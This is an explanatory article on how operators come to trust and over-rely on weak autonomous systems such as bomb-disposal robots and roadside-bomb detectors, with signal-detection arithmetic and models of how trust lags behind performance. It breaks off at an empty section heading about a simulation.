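# Operator trust and over-reliance on weak autonomous systems in war and other high-stakes work

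## The problem and the terms it needs

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers ask when people rely on automatic equipment, when they refuse it, and whether either choice suits what the equipment can do. These questions are harder to answer when the equipment is poor. In combat, aviation, shipping and medicine, people often use an autonomous tool they know works poorly because they have no other. Many come to depend on it, and some keep using it after its performance has dropped.

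Bomb disposal is an ordinary example. In Iraq in 2005, a US team might answer four or five calls a day and send a small remote-controlled robot towards each suspected bomb. In *Fearless warriors*, by the journalist Magnuson, five specialists back from Iraq told the manufacturers that one model took 90 to 120 seconds to start, in areas full of insurgents, and that another performed badly on Iraqi terrain. Robots also drove into ditches and flipped, breaking their antennas, as an operator explained in Stars and Stripes' *Robot mechanics stay busy as machines take a beating* (2008). But without a robot, a technician had to put on a protective suit and walk up to the bomb. One of the five specialists said that the robots had "most definitely saved peoples lives", and Carpenter's *The Quiet Professional* (2013), based on interviews with 23 bomb-disposal personnel, gives distance from the explosive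 as the key reason for using them.

Accepting such a machine seems easy to justify in the robot's case, because its failures mostly waste minutes and spare parts, while a technician's can be fatal. The tradeoff is different when the machine's own mistake can kill someone, as with a system that picks targets.

Two accounts illustrate how dependence on robots can grow. The U.S. Army's *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives* describes a repair shop that kept to a four-hour standard for repairs so that units would not have to risk lives working without a robot. In Emery's *Robots, Airmen defuse unexploded ordnance*, an Air Force technician could not imagine doing the job in Iraq without the robots.

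The operator in Stars and Stripes said it takes "a lot of practice" to know what a robot can and can't do, and at what speed. That comes close to explaining what it would mean to trust the robot as much as it deserves and no more.

A robot can get worse at its job without developing a fault, and still stay in use. Insurgents in Iraq put rocks and chunks of concrete near their bombs to obstruct bomb-disposal robots. The Navy set out in 2007 to replace the models that had been rushed to Iraq, but eight years later it had still fielded no successor, Magnuson reported in *Explosive ordnance disposal robot program at risk of collapse*.

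### What makes a system weak

A *weak autonomous system* is a machine that senses, decides or acts partly by itself, but often gets its task wrong or can do it only in narrow conditions. The *operator* is the person who uses or supervises the system and can accept, check or override what it does.

Weakness depends on the task and the conditions as well as on the machine. The robot that struggled on Iraqi ground worked fine on smooth surfaces. Similarly, a program could match map coordinates to buildings without error, but if its list of buildings is ten years old, it may mark a school as a barracks, and engineers could test the code without finding anything wrong. That program is weak for a commander deciding whether to strike, however well it matches coordinates. An accuracy figure from one setting is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another until someone has checked that the inputs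 are alike.

*Degradation* is a drop in a system's performance after people have started using it, caused by faults, jamming, stale data or changed conditions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

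*Trust* is the operator's expectation that the system will help in a situation of uncertainty and risk. A pilot who expects the autopilot to hold altitude through cloud trusts it, even while it is switched off. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. A pilot who turns the autopilot on and starts reading a chart relies on it, even if he doubts it. Scholars have also used "trust" to mean a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See use it only for the attitude, because an act has other causes, such as workload, and a definition that combines the attitude with the act makes it impossible to ask how much trust contributes to the act.

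*Over-reliance* is relying on a system more than its performance in the present conditions warrants, for example when a driver lets a lane-keeping system steer through roadworks that have covered the lane markings. Counting how often people agree with a machine is not enough to measure over-reliance because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, the count does not show whether they would have reached the same answer alone. To call a particular decision over-reliant, a researcher needs to know the right answer and, ideally, what the person would have done unaided.

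*Automation bias* is a more specific failing, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) cites the UK Post Office, where people trusted a faulty accounting system over substantial contrary evidence, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong advice, and an *omission error* is missing something because the machine did not flag it. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes both in a flight simulation experiment, where volunteers had gauges they knew to be completely reliable and a computer aid they knew to be fallible. Volunteers made commission errors by obeying false prompts that the gauges contradicted, and omission errors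 by overlooking events on the gauges when the aid gave no prompt.

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate calls for. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote in 2016 that he had grown so comfortable with the company's Autopilot driving software that he missed motorway exits while busy with emails and calls (quoted by Kahn and colleagues). Because the definition depends on the error rate, someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails may be using their attention sensibly, and a single failure does not prove otherwise.

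People also rely on systems too little. *Disuse* is leaving a system unused, or rejecting its output, when using it would help. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of their benefit. One form of disuse, the *cry-wolf effect*, is responding slowly or not at all to true alarms after many false ones, as when a nurse is slow to reach a patient in trouble because the same monitor has given false alarms all night. Another form, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is correct or better than one's own judgment, as when a doctor overrules a dosing program that has a better record than the doctor does.

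*Dependence* means that people can no longer do the task acceptably without the system, because skill, staff or procedures have gone. A bomb-disposal unit that uses its robot every day but still drills the manual approach relies on the robot without depending on it. If everyone trained in the manual approach has left, the unit depends on the robot even on days when it doesn't use it. Other writers use the word differently. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues for measuring trust, reliance and dependency separately, but the dependency scale it describes, for users of generative AI, includes such things as mental preoccupation with the tool.

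*Trust calibration* is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do in the present conditions, and the process of reaching that match. An operator with well-calibrated trust sends a robot over a kerb it can climb but keeps it out of a ditch it can't handle. More trust is not always better. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the top answer on a questionnaire, "I trust it completely", as a possible sign of trouble.

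### Why trust and reliance come apart

On the whole, operators' statements about trust predict their behavior poorly. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, pooled published correlations between people's stated trust in automation and how much they used it. (Patton calls use "dependence", but the term here does not imply lost ability.) The average correlation was .15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so only about 2 percent of the variation in use goes along with variation in trust. Trust was somewhat more strongly related to where people looked. The average correlation in the eye-tracking results was −.31, meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to watch it less, though this rests on a handful of results.

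The correlations behind the average range from −.23 to .71, and the highest comes from a study of six people that also produced a −.16. A correlation across people shows whether more trusting people use the machine more, but not whether someone who loses trust in a machine then uses it less. Experiments that change a machine's reliability come closer to testing that. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed these experiments in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that higher reliability raised both trust ratings and use, but raised trust ratings twice as fast.

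In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation available for each. The automation was 70 percent reliable in some five-minute trials and 90 percent reliable in others. The aviators used it at similar rates in both, and neither their general disposition to trust machines nor their trust in this one predicted how long they left it on. Workload mattered more, as they were more likely to accept a prompt to hand over a task when they were busy. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of trust, and the simulator posed no physical danger. Still, the aviators' reliance on the automation was reasonable, since each extra 10 percent of time with it on was associated with about one more point of task score. Ranes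 and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have judged even 70 percent reliability good enough when they had four tasks to do.

People also rely on tools they openly distrust when the alternative has drawbacks. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI invented facts and was weak at mathematics, yet they used it heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less. The paper attributes this largely to social barriers that students face when approaching an expert but not when typing a question. Soldiers have more serious reasons for avoiding the alternative, but those reasons can also keep reliance high while trust is low.

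Conversely, operators may leave a trusted tool unused for purely practical reasons. Lee and See note that they may lack the time to engage the automation, or may find that the effort outweighs the benefit. A technician could have full confidence in a robot and still leave it in the truck because it takes two minutes to start, which is too long to stand in the open.

None of this makes trust irrelevant, and its link to reliance may look weak partly because people are asked about trust at the wrong time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) accepts that a person's general propensity to trust has failed to predict reliance, and proposes that trust reported just after one decision will predict whether the person defers to the machine on the next. This is plausible, since general attitudes predict single acts poorly. But even if it is right, the ordinary survey, which measures trust only once, would still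 be a poor predictor of reliance.

### Where the ideas came from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck, strongly influenced the modern discussion. Designers who think the operator unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation makes both of these jobs harder. Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert may take over as a novice when something has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than usual. People also cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Nor can they check, in real time, the decisions of a computer installed because it decides better than they do, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Automatic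 control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so the paper advises that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The paper is an argument with few measurements of its own, and its strongest points concern automation that mostly works. Bainbridge observes that frequent alarms keep operators in practice, which suggests that a weak system needing constant intervention does less harm to skill than one that is nearly good enough.

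*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the field its standard terms: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use* means the operator's voluntary switching of automation on or off, *misuse* means over-reliance, and *disuse* means under-reliance. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present, which might be disuse, but only if the automation would have done better. Parasuraman and Riley say that disuse is commonly a response to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of bombs and 1 percent of harmless objects. If one object in a thousand is a bomb, then a thousand objects produce about one true alarm and ten false ones, and an operator who stops hurrying has correctly learned that most alarms are false. *Abuse* means that designers and managers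 automate a function without regard for the people left to run it. Abuse can lead operators into both misuse and disuse, so an accident report that stops at the operator's mistake may miss the design or management decision that led to it.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on weak systems comes from very different sources, and much of the disagreement about it arises because people use one kind of evidence to answer questions that need another. For instance, Kahn and colleagues report that US road-safety investigators examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role. These crashes show that misuse can kill, but measuring how common over-reliance is would also require knowing how many drivers misused the software without crashing.

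| Kind of evidence | Main strength | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Works out exactly when a poor tool should beat no tool | Holds only as far as real people and machines fit its assumptions |
| Laboratory experiments | Researchers set the error rate and can trace its effects | Short sessions, low stakes, often small groups |
| Simulated life-and-death decisions | Pose choices that nobody could ethically test for real | Participants know that no one will die |
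| Surveys and field observation | Reach the people who use the tools, where they use them | Stated trust predicts use poorly, and observers seldom know when the machine was wrong |
| Investigations | Reconstruct a real failure in detail from logs and testimony | Start from disasters, so they give no rate, and hindsight colours them |
| Hospital records | Cover many real decisions, often with known outcomes | Patients, staff and practice change along with the tool |
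| Trials of remedies | Compare people with and without a remedy | Often brief, and success with one tool may not carry over to another |

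## Theory: when a weak tool beats no tool

In principle, a poor tool can't worsen the decisions of a perfectly rational operator, who could ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by expressing the gain from an aid as the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using that information badly. The aid does harm when the penalty is bigger than the value.

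A search for roadside bombs shows how this can happen. A team has to check 1,000 road segments, and 10 of them contain a bomb. An operator searching alone finds 50 percent of the bombs. A detector finds 70 percent of them, but it also flags 10 percent of the clear segments. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the standard names for the four possible outcomes. A *hit* is reporting a signal that is there, and a *miss* is failing to report it. A *false alarm* is reporting a signal that isn't there, and a *correct rejection* is reporting nothing when there is no signal. On this road the detector produces 7 hits, 3 misses, 99 false alarms and 891 correct rejections.

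So only 7 of its 106 alarms are real, or 6.6 percent. Parasuraman and Riley's point about rare dangers applies here too, since the *base rate*, the share of segments that contain a bomb, is only 1 percent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to work out the same quantity for systems that flag suspects. With base rate b, hit rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

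b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

A perfect hit rate would raise that share only to 9 percent, whereas cutting false alarms from 10 percent of clear segments to 1 percent would raise it to 41 percent. So an operator who sees mostly false alarms has learned very little about how many bombs the detector misses. The share can be much lower in real searches. Of 200 million items that deminers detected in Cambodia from 1992 to 1998, only 90,000, or about one in 2,200, were anti-personnel mines or explosives, according to RAND's *$50 Million Effort Needed to Speed Removal of Deadly Landmines* (2003).

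A high hit rate doesn't mean much by itself either. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker that rejected everything would catch every error. A detector that flagged all 1,000 segments would have a perfect hit rate, but the operator would still have to search the whole road unaided.

Still, it can be right to set a detector so that most of its alarms are false. Deliç gives a rule for detecting unexploded bombs that accounts for the base rate and how bad each kind of error is. The detector should raise an alarm when the likelihood of its reading over a bomb, divided by the likelihood of that reading over clear ground, reaches a threshold. The threshold falls as misses become worse. Clear segments outnumber mined ones by 99 to 1 here, so if a miss is 990 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag any segment whose reading is at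 least a tenth as likely over a bomb as over clear ground.

### The detection formula

How many bombs the team finds depends on the operator as well as the detector. Let d be the tool's hit rate, c the chance that the operator acts on a true alarm (and so finds the bomb), and s the operator's own hit rate on the bombs for which the tool is silent. Then

aided detection = d·c + (1 − d)·s

The first term covers bombs that the tool flags, and the second covers those that it misses.

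| Situation | d | c | s | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – | – | 50% |
| Tool works, operator still searches everything | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 85% |
| Tool works, operator searches lightly where it is silent | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 73% |
| Tool has degraded unnoticed, operator still searches lightly | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 37% |
| Tool works, operator skips many alarms and searches lightly | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 45% |

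The 85 percent figure assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the tool's, so the operator finds half of the 3 bombs the tool missed. If the operator searches less carefully where the tool is silent, the team's detection rate drops to 73 percent, still well above the 50 percent the operator would find with no tool. If the tool's hit rate then falls to 30 percent and nobody notices, a full search would still bring the team to 65 percent, so even the degraded tool could help. But with the less careful search, the team finds only 37 percent of the bombs, fewer than with no tool.

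The break-even point follows from the formula. If the operator acts on every true alarm, and h is the unaided hit rate, the tool helps when d + (1 − d)·s is greater than h. Solving for d gives

d > (h − s) / (1 − s) = (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 44 percent

If an operator kept searching as well as before, s would equal h and the break-even hit rate would be zero, so any tool with some hits would help. There is therefore no single hit rate at which tools become worth having. The figure of about 70 percent reliability that laboratory researchers have measured is an average over particular tasks and people.

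False alarms can lower c by teaching the operator to skip true alarms. If the operator skips 40 percent of them, the team finds 45 percent of the bombs, even though the detector works exactly as designed. The break-even becomes (h − s) / (c − s), which is now 80 percent. If c drops below 50 percent, even a detector that never misses is worse than none. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed systems like this, in which an automatic monitor alerts a human one. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, they found that the pair may do better than the human alone only when false alarms are fairly rare.

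Some loss through c is hard to avoid, because people who reject false alarms also reject some true ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system in which analysts review security alerts and correctly recognise 90 percent of real attacks. When they review only a small part of the alerts, the system detects 97 percent of attacks but also acts on 12.6 percent of harmless events. When they review every alert, false alarms fall to 0.7 percent and detection falls to 88.5 percent. Whether reviewing every alert is better depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

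### Why operators search less, and why they may not notice the change

Searching less where the tool flags nothing can be sensible. When the tool is working, about one flagged segment in 15 has a bomb, compared with about one unflagged segment in 300. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on people who check AI-written drafts, uses the classic result from search theory that effort should go only where the target is likely enough to be. In its model, as long as the AI's error rate is high enough to make checking worthwhile, a better AI saves a well-calibrated worker time but doesn't change the rate of defects they let through.

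The same theory suggests how the operator should divide search time between flagged and silent segments. Suppose that each extra minute on a segment finds a fixed share of the bombs still hidden there, and that the operator has the same total time as before. The best plan then finds about 97 percent of the bombs on flagged segments and 31 percent of those on silent ones, or 77 percent overall. (The 85 percent in the table takes more time, because the operator searches everything as before and also follows up 106 alarms.) If the tool degrades and flags only 30 percent of the bombs, the operator using this plan still finds 51 percent of them, about as many as with no tool. The danger is therefore in cutting the search on silent segments to almost nothing, which saves time but leaves the team little protection if the tool gets worse.

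Operators may also search less effectively without deciding to. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes the *prevalence effect*, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. A working detector makes bombs rarer on the silent segments, so s could fall even if the operator spends as long on each segment. The formula takes s as given and doesn't model how people come to rely on a tool's silence over weeks or months.

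An operator might not notice a fall in the detector's hit rate. When the rate drops from 70 to 30 percent, the number of alarms on this road only falls from 106 to 102, because almost all of them are false. The silent segments become more than twice as dangerous, but the operator learns this only by finding a bomb there or setting one off. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, make a similar point about software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Cancers are rare among the women screened and the software seldom misses one, so the people reading the X-rays may not see enough misses to notice that the software has improved. A decline could be just as hard to notice.

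### When the tool and the operator miss the same things

The 85 percent in the table also assumes that the operator and the detector miss bombs independently, which may be false even if the operator searches as carefully as before. Suppose half the bombs are easy to find and half are hard, and that the operator alone finds 80 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. If the detector finds 95 percent of the easy bombs and 45 percent of the hard ones, its overall hit rate is still 70 percent, but the team finds only 77.5 percent. A detector with those two figures reversed would have the same overall hit rate but bring the team to 92.5 percent, because it would find more of the bombs that the operator misses.

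Strigini and colleagues built their mammography model around this problem. They use the same formula as above, written in terms of failures and applied separately to each class of case. In one example with made-up but realistic figures, readers miss 18.9 percent of cancers. Nine cancers in ten are easy cases, but cutting the software's misses on them to a tenth lowers the readers' overall miss rate only to 18.7 percent, because readers do nearly as well on easy cases without a correct prompt. The same improvement on the rarer difficult cases lowers the rate to 17.1 percent. An accuracy figure averaged over all cases would not show this difference.

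Overlap can also do harm by leading people to count the same evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who adds an AI's verdict to their own evidence as if the two were independent. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person gives the AI full weight, it makes them less accurate whenever its capability (how informative its evidence is) is below (2λ − 1) times their own. At 90 percent overlap, the AI makes them less accurate if it has less than 80 percent of their capability. At 50 percent overlap or less, the AI does not reduce their accuracy in this way, however weak it is.

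This is an exception to the idea that more information can't hurt, but the loss is small. For a person who is right 76 percent of the time alone, the formula gives a worst case of about one percentage point at 90 percent overlap. The bomb searcher who relied on a degraded detector lost 13 points. Kong and colleagues' model leaves out that larger risk because it assumes the person still examines their own evidence as carefully as before. Their data didn't show the harm either. When 315 online workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older chatbots, accuracy rose by 21 points. The estimated overlap was only 7 to 13 percent, and the workers gave the AI's answers about a quarter of the weight they should have.

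### The costs of using a tool

The formula counts only bombs found. With the light search, the working detector finds 2.3 more bombs than the unaided operator, but the team has to investigate 106 alarms, or about 46 for each extra bomb, leaving aside the time saved on silent segments. If investigating an alarm means standing in the open under possible sniper fire, the tool is worth using only if the expected harm from one investigation is less than about a forty-sixth of the harm from one missed bomb. The answer could reverse if each alarm triggered an air strike instead of an inspection, because 99 of the 106 strikes would be responses to false alarms.

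False alarms can also cause misses. RAND notes that deminers have to dig up each metal item by hand, which tires them and leads to errors. Missed mines were the second leading cause of injuries to deminers in the field, accounting for more than a quarter of accidents.

Operating the tool takes time as well, even when it makes no errors. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991), a NASA-funded report that became a journal article in 1993, argued that operators can therefore be right to leave a working aid unused. Kirlik started from an experiment in which five people each flew a simulated scout helicopter while typing commands to four other aircraft. They could use an autopilot, but it flew at no more than 75 percent of the top manual speed and burned more fuel. The designers expected people to fly by hand and switch on the autopilot whenever they had to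 type, but nobody did. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched back and forth without regard to the typing.

To find out whether this was a mistake, Kirlik calculated the best policy with a Markov decision process, a model in which the best action depends only on the present state. The model had four states, combining manual or automatic control with the presence or absence of typing to do. The autopilot earned one point per second. Manual flying earned more or less than that, depending on the pilot's skill, but earned nothing while the pilot was typing. Typing took 10 seconds on average and came up after about 40 seconds of flying. The model also included the time needed to switch the autopilot on and a penalty for delaying urgent commands.

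A pilot who earns 1.4 points per second while flying by hand averages about 1.1 overall without the autopilot, because the helicopter coasts to a stop during typing. If the autopilot took one second to engage, switching it on for each typing session, as the designers planned, would raise the average to 1.3. If it takes more than seven seconds, the pilot does better never to use it, and in the experiment it took about eight. The plan was even less attractive when commands were urgent and each second of delay lost the pilot five points. It was then best only if the autopilot could be engaged in a second or less. Otherwise the pilot should choose one mode and stay in it, and manual flying is better if it earns over 25 percent more than the autopilot.

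Kirlik concluded that many of the five pilots may have been acting appropriately. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion, because the penalty for delay couldn't be measured precisely and five people are too few to say much about pilots in general. But even if the pilots were wrong, the argument still shows that an aid can perform its own task well and lower the operator's total performance.

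### Better than what?

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) predicts that use of an aid depends on the difference between its reliability and that of manual work. This helps to explain why people at war accept tools that would seem hopeless elsewhere. If nobody can search a road unaided, manual reliability is zero, and any detector that leads to some finds is an improvement.

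A shortage of time has nearly the same effect. Suppose the team can search only 106 segments before a convoy leaves, and finds half the bombs on any segment it searches. If it chooses segments at random, it will find about 0.5 bombs on average. If it searches the 106 that the detector flags, it will find 3.5. Even after the detector's hit rate has fallen to 30 percent, the team will find 1.5, three times as many as without it. The tool only has to beat random choice here, which it does as long as it is more likely to flag a mined segment than a clear one. So the degraded detector is well worth having when the team is short of time, even though it was worse than nothing when the team could search the whole road.

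Todd Burnett, senior enlisted adviser to the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), the US military body set up to counter roadside bombs, said in AFCEA's *Neutralizing the Network to Defeat IEDs* that the organisation wasn't looking for a 95 to 100 percent solution. He said a "50-60 percent solution" in soldiers' hands would not always be right, but it would save lives.

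"Better than nothing" is often the wrong test for a weak tool, because there is usually another option. In *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* (Pellerin, 2010), JIEDDO's director, Michael Oates, said that troops were finding about 50 percent of the bombs used against them. A foot patrol with a local partner and a bomb-sniffing dog sometimes found as many as 80 percent. If such a patrol is available, using a detector that brings a team to 73 percent instead means finding fewer bombs. But Oates added that these patrols faced the greatest risk, because they had to work close to the bombs. A commander might reasonably accept a lower find rate to keep people further away.

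Critics have used the same figures against the technology as a whole. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported that the find rate had stayed at about 50 percent since JIEDDO's creation, despite hundreds of projects, and that dogs, local informants and soldiers' trained eyes still worked best. This is good reason to doubt the spending was worthwhile, but it doesn't show what the rate would have been without the equipment. The bombs were also changing. Burnett said most of those in Afghanistan were buried, unlike many in Iraq, and a growing number contained little metal, which made them harder to detect. The 50 percent figure also describes troops who already had detectors and dogs, so it doesn't measure unaided search.

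Another alternative is to wait for a better tool. RAND estimated in 2003 that a much better mine detector would take five to eight years and about $50 million to develop. Afghanistan alone had recently had 150 to 300 landmine victims a month, so holding back the existing detectors for that long would have made no sense. Usually people can use a weak tool while engineers develop a better one. Waiting is worth considering only if the weak tool would use up money or attention that the better one needs.

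If a convoy would cancel its trip without a detector but goes ahead with one, having the detector increases its risk. At 73 percent detection, the team misses an average of 2.7 of the 10 bombs. The trip may be worth that risk, but the improvement from 50 to 73 percent doesn't justify it, because the convoy wouldn't have driven the road at 50 percent.

The best alternative also changes over time. In 2010 Oates called dogs the best detectors. Less than two years later, The Washington Times (2012) reported that JIEDDO was having "greater statistical success" with handheld sensors and other resources. A unit that turned down a sensor in 2010 because it had a good dog team would have needed to compare the two again.

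## Theory: how trust forms, lags and becomes dependence

An operator who searches everything in the first week may search very little six months later, and may continue to search very little after the tool gets worse. Models of trust are meant to explain how such habits form and why they change so slowly when the tool changes.

### Trust follows performance with a delay

Much of this theory started with a 1992 study in which Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control each of two pumps and a heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the model Lee and Moray built from the results as autoregressive, meaning it predicts trust partly from earlier trust. According to Lee and See, a fault lowers trust most at the start, but part of the effect carries over into later trials and fades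 exponentially. Trust also recovers gradually after a fault.

In this model, reliance depends on both trust in the machine and self-confidence, the operator's expectation of doing the job well by hand. People tend to hand over control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and to take it back when their self-confidence is higher. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

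Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation reporting four experiments with the plant, found that trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards or against automation accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in use of the controllers. Patton's pooled correlation implies only about 2 percent, but it mostly reflects comparisons between people, whereas Lee followed the same people from trial to trial and allowed for their individual biases. Models like Lee's can also use past behavior as a predictor, and someone who left the pump on automatic last time will probably do so again. The high figure therefore shows that a person's history predicts their use of the controllers, but not that trust causes most of that use.

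### A worked example of lag

Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Each time the operator observes an outcome, trust moves 5 percent of the way towards it:

new trust = old trust + 0.05 × (outcome − old trust)

With a tool that works 90 percent of the time, trust settles around 0.9. One failure then lowers it to 0.855. Now suppose jamming cuts the tool's reliability to 0.5. After n more observed outcomes, trust will on average be

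0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95ⁿ

If the operator expects to succeed 70 percent of the time by hand, he takes over when trust drops below 0.7. This happens once 0.95ⁿ falls below one half, after about 14 observed outcomes. If he learns the result of only one use in five, it takes about 70 uses. Assuming he is right about his own ability, each use of the degraded tool causes an average of 0.2 more failures than working by hand, or about 3 extra failures over 14 uses and 14 over 70.

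The delay is sensitive to how trust moves and to which outcomes the operator sees:

| How trust moves, and what the operator sees | Uses before average trust falls below 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 5 percent steps, every outcome | 14 |
| 5 percent steps, one outcome in five | 70 |
| 20 percent steps, every outcome | 4 |
| 10 percent steps after failures, 5 percent after successes, every outcome | 4 |
| 5 percent steps, every success but only one failure in five | Never |

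Bigger steps shorten the delay but make trust swing more with each outcome, so some inertia is useful when outcomes are noisy. With 20 percent steps, two failures in a row lower trust from 0.9 to 0.58, and the operator would abandon a good tool after a little bad luck.

The fourth row is closer to how people behave, since *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that failures change trust more than successes do. This operator notices the degradation quickly but always undervalues the tool. Trust settles at about 0.82 when true reliability is 0.9, and at 0.33 when it is 0.5.

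The last row is the most worrying for weak systems. The operator sees every success, but most failures stay hidden, as when a detector misses a bomb that never goes off. Trust then settles at 0.83 for a tool that fails half the time, and more experience doesn't correct it.

Trust can also lag behind a tool that has improved. An operator who has switched to manual control no longer sees what the automation would have done, so his trust may stay just under 0.7 after engineers have restored the tool to 0.9. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust does not fully recover. The problem is worse for a machine that acts, such as a pump controller, than for one that marks possible targets, because an operator can watch the marks without relying on them.

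The 5 percent rule doesn't account for what people understand about a fault. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. An operator who knows that a sensor fails in rain can stop using it as soon as it rains, without waiting for 14 outcomes. The rule also predicts that the effect of early experience eventually fades, but Lee and See cite evidence that a tool that starts badly gets less trust and use even after it improves.

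### What trust rests on, and how well it fits

Lee and See divide the basis of trust into performance, process and purpose. *Performance* is what the machine does, including its record of success. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A technician might trust a bomb-disposal robot because it has cleared 20 bombs, because its tracks suit the ground, or because its makers designed it to clear roadside bombs.

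The lag example bases trust on performance alone, which is the slowest way to learn about a change. A commander who finds out that a targeting program uses a ten-year-old list of buildings can lower his trust in its process before it marks a school as a target. Trust based on purpose often forms first. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who read an account of what the automation was for had high trust of this kind from the start. Operators probably base much of their early trust in equipment rushed to a war on its stated purpose, since it arrives with a description and very little record of performance.

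Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two other aspects of how well trust matches a machine's capability. One is *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a target recogniser is right 90 percent of the time in open country and 50 percent in towns, and soldiers use it equally in both. An operator who trusts it to be right 70 percent of the time everywhere is calibrated on average but has no resolution, and will rely on it too much in towns and too little in open country.

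*Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, an operator can distrust a robot's arm and still trust its camera. People seem fairly good at making such distinctions, at least in the laboratory, where a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Temporal specificity is how closely trust tracks changes over time. It is low when an operator's trust moves in 5 percent steps.

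### How checking declines

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains complacency mainly in terms of attention. Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one and the operator shifts attention away from the machine. Usually nothing bad happens, so the operator learns to check less and less, until a noticeable failure interrupts the process.

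In the earlier example, an operator who skips checks may learn of few of the tool's failures. If the tool works 90 percent of the time and the operator learns the result of one skipped check in five, they learn of a failure after only 2 of every 100 skipped checks. If reliability falls to 50 percent, that rises to only 10 in 100, so the other 90 skipped checks seem to do no harm even though the tool fails half the time.

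Trust reinforces the process. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. If someone who trusts the tool checks one result in ten instead of one in five, the 70 uses become 140. Lee and See note that trust can even keep growing despite occasional faults, because the operator checks less often and misses them.

These loops can also magnify small differences between people. An operator who trusts the automation slightly more than himself switches it on, sees it work and trusts it more, while a colleague who trusts it slightly less than himself stays on manual and learns nothing about how it performs. Something similar might happen to whole teams. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, point out that most research covers only hours or days and assumes trust converges over time. They argue that on long missions,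 such as deep-space exploration, small disturbances might leave trust at quite different levels.

### A simulation in which the worst robot ended with the most trust

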